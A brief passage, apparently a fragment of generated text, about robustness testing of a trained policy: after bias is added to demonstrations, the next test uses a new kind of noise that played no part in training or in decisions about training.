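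The engineer might respond by adding a bias to the next round of demonstrations. The policy will then have trained on bias, so the next test needs another type of noise that has not been used in training or in any decision about training.
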